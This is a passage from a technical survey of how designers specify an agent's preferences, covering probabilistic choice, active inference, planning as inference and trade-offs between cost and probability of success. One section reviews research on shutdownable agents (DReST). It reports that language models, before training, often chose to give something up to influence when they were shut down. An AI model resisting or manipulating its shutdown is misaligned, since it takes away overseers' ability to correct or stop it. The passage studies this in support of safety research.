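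Subramani and colleagues leave open whether reasonable objectives can violate the axioms. The answer seems to depend on where the 0.95 came from. If it stands in for how bad failures are, the designer would do better to state that as a penalty, and a reward will then express the aim. The agent may then always choose quick or never choose it, as that penalty implies. If a regulator or a contract sets the limit, no penalty reproduces it, and the designer needs a method that handles constraints directly. Skalse and Abate cite existing learning algorithms for constraints and for strict priorities. They also suggest that, if the aim is a smooth function of several expected rewards, an algorithm could improve the policy by following the slope of that function.

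## Stating preferences as probabilities of states and actions

Designers can also state a preference directly as a probability by specifying how often an agent should be in a state or choose an action. Such a number is easy to misread because it can stand for three different aims.

Suppose a guard robot is given the instruction "gate 0.8, yard 0.2". If the numbers only mean that the gate matters more, the robot should maximise its chance of being at the gate, so it will never visit the yard. If they are a target distribution, the robot should match them and spend a fifth of its time in the yard. A third approach, conditioning on success, starts from a model of what the robot might do and keeps only the simulated runs that succeed. The robot then takes each action as often as it occurs in those runs, which generally produces different behaviour from both maximising and matching.

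### Alice's two bars

Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, argue that people should state preferences directly as probabilities. In their example, Alice likes to go to the first of two bars on 55% of evenings and to the second on 45%. If the two bars have different rewards, an agent that maximises reward always goes to the bar with the higher one. If the rewards are equal, every percentage is equally good. No choice of rewards therefore makes 55% the only best policy, and the same is true of any other mixture.

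The usual remedy is to change how the agent chooses. It picks each option with a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward:

$$\Pr(\text{first}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}.$$

Dividing this by the probability of the second bar leaves $e^{r_1 - r_2}$, so

$$r_1 - r_2 = \log\frac{\Pr(\text{first})}{\Pr(\text{second})} = \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.2.$$

The difference in reward between two options is the logarithm of the odds that this agent chooses the one with the higher reward. It chooses that option with probability 55% when the difference is 0.2 and 99.3% when it is 5, whereas a maximiser behaves the same way in both cases.

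Tolpin and Dobkin object to researchers' common description of such an agent as "approximately optimal", which suggests that it tries to maximise and sometimes makes mistakes. In their view, Alice isn't making a mistake on 45% of evenings. Sometimes she wants company and loud music, and sometimes she wants to read a book over her drink. Her friend Bob eats scrambled eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest, and he would be less happy with eggs every day.

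Alice also wants to meet Bob, and we need to express how much as a probability. Tolpin and Dobkin imagine that Alice knows which bar Bob is going to and has no other reason to prefer either bar. The probability that she would then choose Bob's bar measures how much she wants to meet him. If it is 0.9, the reward for a meeting is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2.

In reality Alice has only a belief that Bob will go to the first bar, with some probability $b$. She expects a meeting there with probability $b$ and at the second bar with probability $1-b$, so the log-odds of her choosing the first bar are

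$$0.2 + (2b - 1) \times 2.2.$$

At $b = 0.55$ she goes to the first bar 60% of the time, and if she is sure that Bob will be there, 92% of the time. If Bob has the same preferences and each reasons about the other's reasoning, the probability rises with each round of this reasoning but levels off at about 85%.

### Whether variety needs a new kind of preference

Tolpin and Dobkin conjecture that all preferences are naturally probabilistic and that rewards are an indirect way to encode them. On this view, maximising reward finds only the most probable behaviour in a distribution of good behaviour.

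The log-odds formula converts between choice probabilities and rewards in either direction, so it can't show which of the two is more basic. The conjecture therefore has to rest on examples like the bars and the breakfasts, and a defender of rewards has a good reply to those.

Bob presumably eats porridge because he is tired of eggs. If the state includes his recent breakfasts, a reward can depend on them. For Alice, the state can count her visits to each bar over 20 evenings, with a reward of 1 for each of the first 11 visits to the first bar and each of the first 9 visits to the second. An agent that maximises total reward then goes to the first bar on exactly 55% of evenings. Alternatively, the state could include her mood. She would then choose the best bar for each mood, and her choices would look random only to someone who didn't know her mood.

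The counting reward produces a rota, and anyone who knows the rota can predict where Alice will be. That is fine for breakfast, but a burglar could exploit a guard's rota, so some designers need the choice itself to be random.

### Rewarding an agent for choosing at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) worry that an advanced artificial agent with the wrong goals might resist being shut down. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, they propose training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. They get the agent to choose randomly by making its reward depend on history and hiding that history from it.

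They say that an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Alice's 55% would count as a lack of preference under this definition, whereas Tolpin and Dobkin treat that probability as her preference.

Their training method, DReST (short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories"), groups many short runs into a series. In run $i$ of the series, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

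$$\lambda^{\,N - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, $k$ is the number of lengths the agent can choose from, and $m$ is the largest total coin value available at the chosen length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so a length earns less reward each time the agent repeats it. The agent can't tell the runs in a series apart, so it can't systematically alternate between lengths.

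In a series of two runs, each with one of two possible lengths, and with λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects as much as it can earns 1 in the first run. In the second, it earns $0.9^{0.5} \approx 0.949$ if the run has the same length as the first and $0.9^{-0.5} \approx 1.054$ if it has the other length.

| Way of choosing the length | Expected total |
|---|---|
| the same length both times | 1.949 |
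| a fair coin toss in each run | 2.001 |
| one length, then the other | 2.054 |

Alternating between lengths would be best, but the agent would have to know which run it is in. Among policies that treat both runs alike, tossing a fair coin in each run is the only best one. This is compatible with the result that a mixture is never the only best policy, because that result concerns a coin tossed once at the outset. One toss for the whole series would give the same length twice and earn 1.949. Thornley and colleagues prove more generally that, in any series of at least two runs, a policy that maximises the expected total chooses all available lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

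DReST was tested in small grid worlds. In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Ten agents were trained with DReST and ten with an ordinary coin reward. Each agent trained for 2,048 series of 64 runs.

| Measure | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|
| randomness of the run length, in bits (at most 1) | 0.199 | 0.9945 |
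| coins collected, as a share of the most available at the chosen length | 0.936 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and went for the best coin whether or not they pressed it. They also learned about as fast as the ordinary agents, so Thornley and colleagues conclude that making an agent shutdownable takes little extra training in this setting.

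The second row of the table compares each agent with the best result at the length it chose, so it ignores the coins an agent gives up by choosing a short run. Before discounting, a DReST agent that picks the best coin collects 2.5 on average, while an agent that always presses the button collects 3. This loss is a deliberate part of the proposal, but it would grow if long runs offered much more. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and that we need to know how likely agents are to resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept it.

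Outside a grid world, the designer may not know $m$, so Thornley and colleagues dropped the division by $m$ and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. With values from 0.1 to 10, the randomness stayed above 0.5 bits, equivalent to a split of about 89 to 11. An approximate value of $m$ is therefore enough to keep the choice fairly random.

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be of little use. Thornley and colleagues argue that training an agent to choose randomly between trajectory lengths should make it unwilling to spend resources on changing the odds of each length. Someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it is wasting money. Resisting shutdown usually takes resources, so such an agent should not resist. They acknowledge that this step is somewhat speculative.

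In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. Their DReST agents collected 11% more of the available coins than ordinary agents when trained with PPO, and 18% more with A2C, both standard learning algorithms. The researchers also tested two language models in new situations where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. According to a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 after training, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, this was the most likely choice on 59% of prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama. Afterwards, the shares were 1% and 0%. These results support the speculative step, but a probability of 0.30 is far from a reliable refusal to interfere.

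### Measuring the distance from a target distribution

Alice can go to either bar whenever she likes, so she can match any percentages. An agent in an MDP controls only its actions, so there may be no policy that produces the target distribution exactly. In that case, the designer needs a measure of how far a policy's distribution is from the target.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $Q(s)$ is the probability of each state under the agent's policy and $C(s)$ is the target, the divergence is

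$$D(Q \,\|\, C) = \sum_s Q(s) \log\frac{Q(s)}{C(s)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$D(Q \,\|\, C) = -\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log C(s)] - H(Q), \qquad H(Q) = -\sum_s Q(s)\log Q(s).$$

The first term is minus the expected value of a reward, where being in state $s$ earns $\log C(s)$. The second is minus the entropy $H(Q)$, which measures how spread out the states are. An agent that minimises the divergence therefore maximises expected reward plus entropy. With the two bars as the states:

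| Alice goes to the first bar | Expected reward | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | −0.598 | 0 | 0.598 |
| never | −0.799 | 0 | 0.799 |
| 50% of the time | −0.698 | 0.693 | 0.005 |
| 55% of the time | −0.688 | 0.688 | 0 |

"Always" has the highest expected reward, but entropy makes 55% the best choice overall. It can do this because it is not linear in the probabilities.

The same term can cause trouble in the two-route example. Suppose a designer who strongly prefers the goal sets a target probability of 0.9 for being at the goal after a long run and 0.1 for being elsewhere. Always-quick matches this target exactly. Always-patient ends at the goal with probability 1, so its divergence is $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105, and the agent chooses quick. If the designer raises the target to 0.95, an even mixture of the two routes matches it exactly. Always-patient is the closest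 match among all mixtures only when the target is 1.

### When active inference maximises reward

Active inference is a theory of behaviour from neuroscience that describes preferences as a target probability distribution. The agent predicts the consequences of its actions and tries to keep them close to this target. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with reward maximisation, in which the agent tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state. An active inference agent instead divides its time among states in proportion to its preferences.

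Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out when the two agree. In an MDP with known transition probabilities, the quantity an active inference agent minimises is the divergence from the target. They build the target from a reward $R$ by making $C(s)$ proportional to $e^{\beta R(s)}$. The divergence is then

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_Q[R] - H(Q) + \text{constant}.$$

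A larger β gives the reward more weight relative to entropy. As β grows without limit, the target concentrates on the states with the highest reward, and every action sequence that minimises the divergence also maximises expected reward. Entropy then matters only when several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, and it favours the one that leads to the widest range of states.

In the two-route example, a finite β is enough for Patient to score higher than Quick if the agent must commit to one route. Let $c$ be the target probability of being at the goal. Quick has an entropy advantage of 0.325 and a reward disadvantage of $0.1\log(c/(1-c))$, so Patient scores higher when the log-odds exceed 3.25, which happens when $c$ is above about 0.963.

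A second condition concerns planning. The standard active inference method considers every sequence of future actions and chooses the first action whose sequences have the largest total weight. Many of those sequences contain later choices that the agent would never make. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this method maximises reward in the large-β limit when the agent plans one step ahead, but not for longer plans. A newer version works backwards from the last step, assuming that the agent will choose well at each later step, and maximises reward over any finite number of steps. With ten steps and a reward for being at the goal at the end, it would therefore try patient nine times and then choose quick.

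An active inference agent also values information if it doesn't know the transitions or can't see the state. When Sajid and colleagues removed the reward from a version of Frozen Lake, their active inference agent still explored to improve its model. An agent using Q-learning, a common method for learning from rewards, had no such incentive.

Some proponents of active inference claim that it includes expected utility as a special case. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, challenges this with a paraglider who must choose between two mountains. The path up the first reaches a height of 1 km with probability 0.6, and the path up the second reaches 1.5 km with probability 0.4. Otherwise, either path ends in a chasm at height 0. The expected heights are equal and so are the entropies, so an active inference agent with height as its reward is indifferent. An expected-utility agent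 prefers the first mountain if it is cautious and the second if it likes risk.

The designer can build caution into the target by replacing height with, say, its square root. The active inference agent then prefers the first mountain too, so the example shows less than it seems to. Kuhn also shows formally that, in an MDP, an expected-utility agent that can process only a limited amount of information behaves like an active inference agent, which suggests that the two are closely related.

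*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) studies how the choice of target affects learning. The agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite corner without knowing in advance what their moves would do. A "hard" target put almost all its probability on one square, while a "soft" one also gave some to nearby squares. Some agents had a single target for the whole run, and others had a separate target for each step, which marked out a path.

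With a hard target for each step, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft step-by-step targets, agents took longer to learn and still sometimes failed in later episodes. With a single target, agents with a soft target were at the goal 15% of the time and those with a hard target 14.2%. The maximum was 20%, because an agent could be at the goal in at most one of an episode's five steps. With only ten agents of each kind, the difference is too small to favour soft targets. Step-by-step targets had a much larger effect, but the agents that followed them learned less about the rest of the grid, and the designer had to know a good path already.

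### Conditioning on success

"Planning as inference" methods treat the choice of actions as a problem in statistics. In the simplest version, we assume that the agent succeeded and calculate which actions it probably took.

In the two-route example, suppose the agent commits to one route for a whole run, and our model gives both routes a prior probability of 0.5. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{quick} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.474.$$

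An agent that acts on this result chooses quick with probability 0.474 and patient with probability 0.526. It reaches the goal with probability 0.953, but would reach it with probability 1 if it always chose patient. Both routes usually succeed, so a run's success is only weak evidence of which route it took.

The result is worse if the model chooses again at every visit to the start. If it chooses each option with equal probability, it reaches the goal with probability 0.9091, and the first choice is the quick option in 49.5% of the successful runs. An agent that chooses the quick option with probability 0.495 at every visit raises its chance of success only to 0.9093.

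The underlying problem is that conditioning on success selects for luck as well as good choices. In the successful runs, quick always leads to the goal, because conditioning has removed every run in which it led to the trap. The real agent still falls into the trap one time in ten. Tolpin and Dobkin describe this mistake as conditioning on the future as though it were the present. In one of their examples, Alice wants to avoid Bob, who goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. She should always go to the second bar, where she would avoid him 55% of the time. Under a method that conditions on where Bob will be, she goes to the second bar only 55% of the time. The method predicts that she will always avoid him, but she would actually avoid him 50.5% of the time.

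We can recover the maximising policy by requiring more successes. If the agent uses the same route in $n$ separate runs and all of them succeed, the odds of the quick route against the patient one are $0.9^n$ to 1. After 44 successes, the probability of the quick route is about 1%.

When transitions are deterministic, conditioning on one success is enough, because each plan either always succeeds or always fails, and conditioning removes exactly the plans that fail. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) show that randomness in the environment separates planning from the usual kinds of statistical inference. They also find that researchers have used "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations.

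One of these, maximum a posteriori inference, looks for the single most probable successful history. In the two-route example, that history is taking the quick route and arriving, which has probability 0.9. The most probable successful history on the patient route is arriving on the first try, which has probability 0.1, so the method picks the wrong route.

Another type of inference, marginal maximum a posteriori, averages over random outcomes but searches for a sequence of actions fixed in advance. This is a serious limitation when the agent needs to react to what happens. In the earlier example with a target total, the best policy is to play safe after a gain and gamble after a loss, which no fixed sequence can do.

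Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues define "planning inference" to avoid both problems. It averages over luck and maximises over policies that can react:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_\pi \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[e^{\lambda R}\right],$$

where $R$ is the total reward and λ now sets the agent's taste for risk. As λ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary maximum expected reward. For the goal reward, λ makes no difference to the choice of policy. The total is then either 0 or 1, so the expectation equals $1 + (e^\lambda - 1)\,p(\pi)$, which always increases with the reaching probability.

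In tests on 5,000 small random MDPs with an all-or-nothing reward at the end, even an approximate version of planning inference beat exact versions of the other methods when transitions were highly random. The exact versions of the two older methods beat the approximation when transitions were almost deterministic.

### Inferring a policy from its expected reward

In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) keeps expected total reward, $J$, as the measure of a policy and treats the policy as the unknown. Each deterministic policy receives a weight of $e^{J}$. Because the method averages over luck before taking the exponential, a policy gets no extra credit for lucky runs. Tolpin interprets the remaining randomness as uncertainty about which policy people prefer. With the goal reward, quick has weight $e^{0.9}$ and patient has weight $e^{1}$, so the agent commits to quick with probability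 0.475.

Entropy-regularised learning, a common alternative, adds the entropy of the agent's choice to the reward at every visit to a state. Tolpin illustrates the difference with an agent that can either end the run for a reward of 1 or take an action that earns nothing and returns it to the start half the time. The rewarding action has a probability of 0.73 when whole policies are weighted, but only 0.55 under entropy regularisation, because the agent receives the entropy bonus again each time it returns to the start.

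In the two-route example, the value $V$ of the start under entropy regularisation satisfies

$$V = \log\left(e^{0.9} + e^{0.1 + 0.9V}\right).$$

The solution is about 2.74, which is too large to be a probability. The agent chooses quick with probability 0.16 at each visit, but it visits so often that it uses quick in most runs.

| Rule in the two-route example | Runs that use quick | Probability of reaching the goal |
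|---|---|---|
| maximise the reaching probability | 0% | 1 |
| match a target of 0.9 at the goal | 100% | 0.900 |
| condition on success, commit to a route | 47.4% | 0.953 |
| condition on success, choose afresh at each visit | 90.7% | 0.909 |
| weight policies by exponentiated reward, commit to a route | 47.5% | 0.952 |
| maximise reward plus entropy at each visit | 65.5% | 0.935 |

The last two rows depend on the size of the goal reward, which makes no difference to a maximiser. With a goal reward of 50 instead of 1, the agent that commits to a route uses quick in 0.7% of runs, and the entropy-regularised agent uses it in about 6%.

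## What a goal set leaves out: cost, time and side effects

Frozen Lake showed that maximising the reaching probability doesn't discourage wasted steps, and it doesn't discourage other costs or damage either. In the two-route example, an agent that keeps trying patiently and dents a door each time still reaches the goal with probability 1. If one policy is even slightly more likely than the rest to reach the goal, the agent has to follow it, regardless of the costs or damage.

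### A goal as a partial preference

Haddawy and Hanks (1998) argue in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* that maximising the probability of a goal is the same as maximising expected utility only if utility takes just two values, a high one for every history that ends in the goal and a low one for every other history. Suppose a cheap success is worth 1, an expensive success 0.9 and a failure 0. A plan that succeeds expensively with probability 0.99 is more likely to reach the goal than one that succeeds cheaply with probability 0.98, but its expected utility is lower (0.891 compared with 0.98).

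Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, define a goal in a way that allows for such differences. A condition is a goal if meeting it is at least as good as not meeting it when everything else stays the same. In their example, a hungry monkey wants bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without.

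Under this definition, goals let us rank two outcomes only if one meets every goal that the other meets and they are otherwise alike. Real plans almost always differ in time or materials, so goals alone rarely settle which plan to choose. Whether something is a goal can also depend on how we describe the outcomes. Wearing a raincoat is better than not wearing one in the rain but worse in the sun, so neither wearing one nor going without is a goal in general. Being dry is closer to what the wearer wants.

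Haddawy and Hanks fill the gap by adding a term for resources such as time, fuel and wear on equipment. In the simplest version of their model, the utility of a history is

$$U = k_1 U_1 + \dots + k_n U_n + k_R U_R,$$

where $U_1, \dots, U_n$ measure how well the history meets each goal and $U_R$ measures what it consumes. The ratio of two weights says how much of one thing the agent will give up for another. The sum makes sense only if the value of each part doesn't depend on the others. A truck that must be both fuelled and loaded by seven is of little use with only one of the two done, so Haddawy and Hanks treat "fuelled and loaded" as a single goal.

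### Paying 990 for one more chance in a hundred

Researchers in probabilistic planning have proposed several ways to combine cost with the probability of success. We can compare them on a choice between two policies. Policy A reaches the goal with probability 0.99 and has a cost of 1,000. Policy B reaches it with probability 0.98 and has a cost of 10. Each policy incurs its cost at the start, and a failed run ends in a trap.

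| The agent is to | Choice | Where the choice flips |
|---|---|---|
| maximise the reaching probability | thorough | never, whatever the costs |
| minimise expected cost, with costs continuing in the trap | none | both expected costs are infinite |
| minimise expected cost plus a penalty $D$ for failure | depends on $D$ | thorough if $D$ is above 99,000 |
| maximise probability first, then minimise cost | thorough | never, whatever the costs |
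| minimise cost with a success probability of at least $\theta$ | depends on $\theta$ | cheap up to 0.98, thorough at 0.99, a mixture in between |
| minimise the average cost of successful runs | cheap | never, whatever success is worth |
| maximise GUBS utility with $u(C) = e^{-0.001C}$ | depends on $K$ | thorough if $K$ is above about 60.6 |

The standard objective in this field is to minimise the expected total cost, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)]$, where $c(s, a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Like the undiscounted step penalty, this objective fails when no policy is certain to reach the goal and the agent keeps incurring costs in the trap, because every policy then has an infinite expected cost.

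If costs stop at the trap, failing can lower the total cost. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, gives an example with three ways to start. Two cost 1 and 2, and each reaches the goal with probability 0.95. The third costs −1 but reaches the goal with probability 0.05. Their expected total costs are 1.1, 2.1 and −0.9, so an agent that minimises expected cost picks the third, which nearly always fails.

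### A price on failure

The simplest repair is to charge a penalty $D$ for failure and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}] + D\,(1 - p(\pi)).$$

Thorough then has a value of $1{,}000 + 0.01D$ and cheap has $10 + 0.02D$. The two are equal at $D = 99{,}000$, which is the extra cost of 990 divided by the extra probability of 0.01. In the two-route example, with a cost of 1 per step, quick costs $1 + 0.1D$ and patient costs 10, so the agent chooses patient once $D$ exceeds 90.

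Kolobov and colleagues found that, with a fixed penalty $D$ for the trap, a state from which the agent can still reach the goal may have a higher expected cost than the trap itself. Suppose $D$ is 100 and the only action in some state costs 1.01, reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to the trap. The expected cost from that state is $1.01 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100.01$. A higher penalty would fix this state, but for every $D$ there is another state with the same problem. They therefore let the agent give up in any state at a cost of $D$. No state then has an expected cost above $D$, and standard methods for minimising expected cost apply again, because giving up is equivalent to an action that costs $D$ and always reaches the goal.

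The penalty can still make very different policies equally good. In another of their examples, the penalty $D$ is 4, one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and another costs 3 and always succeeds. Both have an expected cost of 3.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that each environment has a threshold above which every penalty leads to the same best policies as putting probability first. They know of no principled way to find the threshold but say a good value is usually easy to guess. On their benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 was always enough, and solving the problem with a penalty was at least ten times as fast as putting probability first. For the choice between thorough and cheap, 500 would be far too low.

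In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado (2017) prove that no fixed penalty $D$ for failure gives the highest probability of reaching the goal in every environment. For any $D$, there can be an environment where the certain route costs more than $D$ and a slightly risky one costs almost nothing, so the agent takes the risky one. They prove the same for a fixed discount factor on costs. They count this against both methods, but it is a defect only if the designer wants probability to come first in every environment. A designer who values success at $D$ does not want the agent to incur a cost above $D$ to achieve it.

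### Probability first, cost second

Some failures seem too bad to be assigned a finite cost. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbers on Mount Everest, for whom a fatal accident is infinitely bad and every plan carries some risk. They propose choosing, among the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, the one whose successful runs have the lowest average cost. This is the same rule that shortened the walk on Frozen Lake, with cost in place of steps.

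As before, they delete every action that lowers the highest reaching probability, $v(s)$. They then replace each transition probability with

$$\frac{P(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

This is the probability of moving to $s'$ given that the run eventually succeeds. A trap has $v = 0$, so it disappears from the new process, and minimising expected cost in that process is an ordinary problem with a finite answer. In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, the rule rejects the start that earns money. Of the other two, it picks the one whose successful runs cost 1.05 on average over the one whose successful runs cost 2.05.

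Cost only breaks ties between policies that are equally likely to reach the goal. Freire and Delgado prove that the agent will accept an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability. In their example, a person can swim across a river above a waterfall or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Because the bridge is completely safe, the person must walk there, even if swimming from a much closer point carries almost no risk. Crispino (2023), in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta*, makes the same point about a traveller who must take a taxi to the airport at any price if it is slightly more reliable than the bus. Both examples show the practical effect of strict priority violating the continuity axiom.

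The tie-break also ignores the cost of failed runs. Suppose two policies both succeed with probability 0.95. One costs 10 when it succeeds and a million when it fails, and the other costs 11 either way. The agent picks the first, although its expected cost is about 50,000.

### A required probability of success

The designer can instead set a minimum probability $\theta$ of reaching the goal and minimise expected cost subject to it. If $\theta$ is 0.985, the agent chooses the thorough and cheap policies with equal probability, at an expected cost of 505. Raising $\theta$ by a further 0.001 adds 99 to the expected cost. That is a rate of 99,000 per unit of probability, which equals the penalty at which the two policies tied.

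This agent gains nothing from exceeding the minimum probability $\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.97 and the agent can give up for free, its best policy is to give up at the start of about 1% of runs and use cheap in the rest, which lowers the expected cost from 10 to 9.90. If the designer sets $\theta$ higher than any policy can reach, the problem has no solution.

Discounting the costs causes a different failure. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, require the agent to reach the goal with the highest possible probability and to minimise its discounted cost. In their example the agent can wait for free or pay 1 to enter the goal. If it pays with probability $\delta$ at each step, it reaches the goal with certainty for every positive $\delta$, and its discounted cost is

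$$\frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

At γ = 0.9, this cost is 1 if the agent acts at once and 0.09 if $\delta$ is 0.01. The cost keeps falling as $\delta$ shrinks, but at $\delta = 0$ the agent never reaches the goal, so there is no best policy. Adding a small cost for each step of waiting doesn't always fix this. If that cost is 0.1 and γ is 0.8, waiting forever has a total discounted cost of only 0.5, compared with 1 for acting at once, so the agent still gains by delaying.

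Savas and colleagues show how to get arbitrarily close to the lowest cost. They delete the actions that lower the probability of reaching the goal, find the lowest-cost policy among the remaining actions, and then give every other remaining action a small probability so that the agent cannot wait forever. Deciding whether a policy exists below a given cost is NP-complete if the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state.

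### Counting only successful runs

The average cost of successful runs is finite whenever success is possible, but it is a flawed objective because an agent can lower it by abandoning difficult cases. Suppose half of all jobs turn out to be easy and cost 10, and the other half hard and cost 1,000. An agent that finishes every job averages 505 per success, while one that gives up on every hard job averages 10 but fails half the time.

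Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, study the corresponding problem for rewards. In their example, a run goes one of two ways with equal probability. On one branch it reaches the goal with a reward of $r$. On the other, the agent can go straight to the goal for nothing, or gamble. Each gamble earns 1 but ends the run in failure half the time. If the agent gambles $n$ times and then goes to the goal, its average reward over successful runs is

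$$r + \frac{n - r}{2^n + 1}.$$

With $r = 10$, going straight to the goal always succeeds and has an average reward of 5. The best policy gambles 12 times first. Its average reward is slightly above 10, but it succeeds in just over half of runs. The gambles mainly remove low-reward runs from the average.

This example also shows why the objective is hard to compute. The agent has to count its gambles, so it can't choose the best action from the current state alone. The best number of gambles is $r + 2$, which depends on a reward from the branch the run did not take, so a planner can't work out the best action from what may still happen alone. Baier and colleagues prove that even deciding whether the best average exceeds a given number is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. They propose the quantity mainly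 for analysing systems, for example to find the highest expected repair cost if a certain fault occurs. The incentive to fail matters less in that use than in an objective for an agent.

### GUBS: a fixed utility for success

Freire and Delgado's own proposal, GUBS (short for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantics"), evaluates a history with total cost $C$ by

$$U = u(C) + K \cdot [\text{goal reached}],$$

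where the bracket is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent maximises the expected value of $U$. The function $u$ falls as cost rises but stays between a lower limit $U_{\min}$ and an upper limit $U_{\max}$. If $K$ is larger than $U_{\max} - U_{\min}$, every success is better than every failure, and a cheaper success is better than a more expensive one. This is close to Haddawy and Hanks's sum with a single all-or-nothing goal.

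For the choice between thorough and cheap, take $u(C) = e^{-0.001C}$, which runs from 1 at no cost down to 0. A failed run keeps paying in the trap, so its utility is 0. The expected utilities are

$$0.99\,(e^{-1} + K) \approx 0.364 + 0.99K \quad\text{for thorough},$$
$$0.98\,(e^{-0.01} + K) \approx 0.970 + 0.98K \quad\text{for cheap}.$$

They are equal at $K \approx 60.6$, where the ranking flips. This point depends on how quickly utility falls with cost. With $u(C) = e^{-0.0001C}$, a cost of 1,000 matters much less, and the ranking flips at $K \approx 8.3$.

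Freire and Delgado also prove a limit that doesn't depend on the costs at all. An agent can prefer a policy with a lower reaching probability $p'$ to one with a higher probability $p$ only if

$$\frac{p'}{p} > \frac{K}{U_{\max} - U_{\min} + K}.$$

With utilities between 0 and 1, any $K$ of at least 98 therefore guarantees that thorough ranks above cheap, even if thorough costs a billion. The designer can choose this $K$ without knowing anything about the environment, which isn't possible with a penalty or a discount factor.

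*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, by Crispino, Freire and Delgado, calls a rule "α-strong" if, whenever it prefers one policy to another, the ratio $p'/p$ of their probabilities of reaching the goal is at least α. A rule that puts probability first is 1-strong. Penalties and discounting guarantee no α above 0. GUBS can achieve any α below 1, and so can a version of the minimum-probability rule. In the paper's example, a traveller who leaves for the airport now arrives in time with probability 0.999, compared with 0.998 for leaving in two hours. A value of $K$ above 998 rules out the later departure, however much the traveller would enjoy two more hours at home.

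Ranking every success above every failure does not stop an agent from accepting a much lower chance of success. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a $K$ just above 1 is enough to produce that ranking, yet an agent with that $K$ may give up certain success for a 51% chance if the saving is large enough. The designer has to decide separately how much probability the agent may trade away.

### Remembering what the agent has spent

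A GUBS agent may need to know how much it has already spent. Suppose $K$ is 30, so the agent would choose cheap at the start of a run. If it has already spent $C$ before it faces the choice, the utility of cost is smaller by a factor of $e^{-0.001C}$ for both policies, while the utility of success is still 30. Cheap is now better only if

$$0.606\,e^{-0.001C} > 30 \times 0.01,$$

which holds until $C$ reaches about 703. Beyond that, the agent chooses thorough. This resembles the mistake of persisting with a project because of money already spent, but it follows from the shape of $u$. Each further unit of cost lowers utility by less than the one before, so an agent that has already spent a lot gives up less by spending more.

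Koenig and colleagues note that exponential functions are the only non-linear utilities of total cost that let an agent ignore the cost it has already incurred, because that cost multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor. Once $K$ is added, the agent can no longer ignore it. An exponential $u$ still helps, though, because the best policy stops changing when the accumulated cost passes some level. Beyond that level, the agent maximizes the probability of reaching the goal and uses expected exponential utility to break ties.

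Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, use this to compute exact policies for the exponential version, eGUBS. Their algorithm first finds the policy that puts probability first, then computes an accumulated cost, $C_{\max}$, from which that policy is certain to be best. To get $C_{\max}$, it repeats the calculation that gave 703 above for every state and action and takes the largest result. Finally, it works backwards from $C_{\max}$ to 0, finding the best action for each state at each accumulated cost. If costs are whole numbers, the algorithm needs about $C_{\max}$ copies of the state space.

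They tested it on a version of the river problem with $K = 1$ and $u(C) = e^{-0.1C}$. Each step costs 1, and even walking along the bank carries a 1% risk of falling in at each step, so no route is certain to reach the goal.

| Distance to the bridge | Rule | Probability of success | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | probability first | 0.921 | 47.8 |
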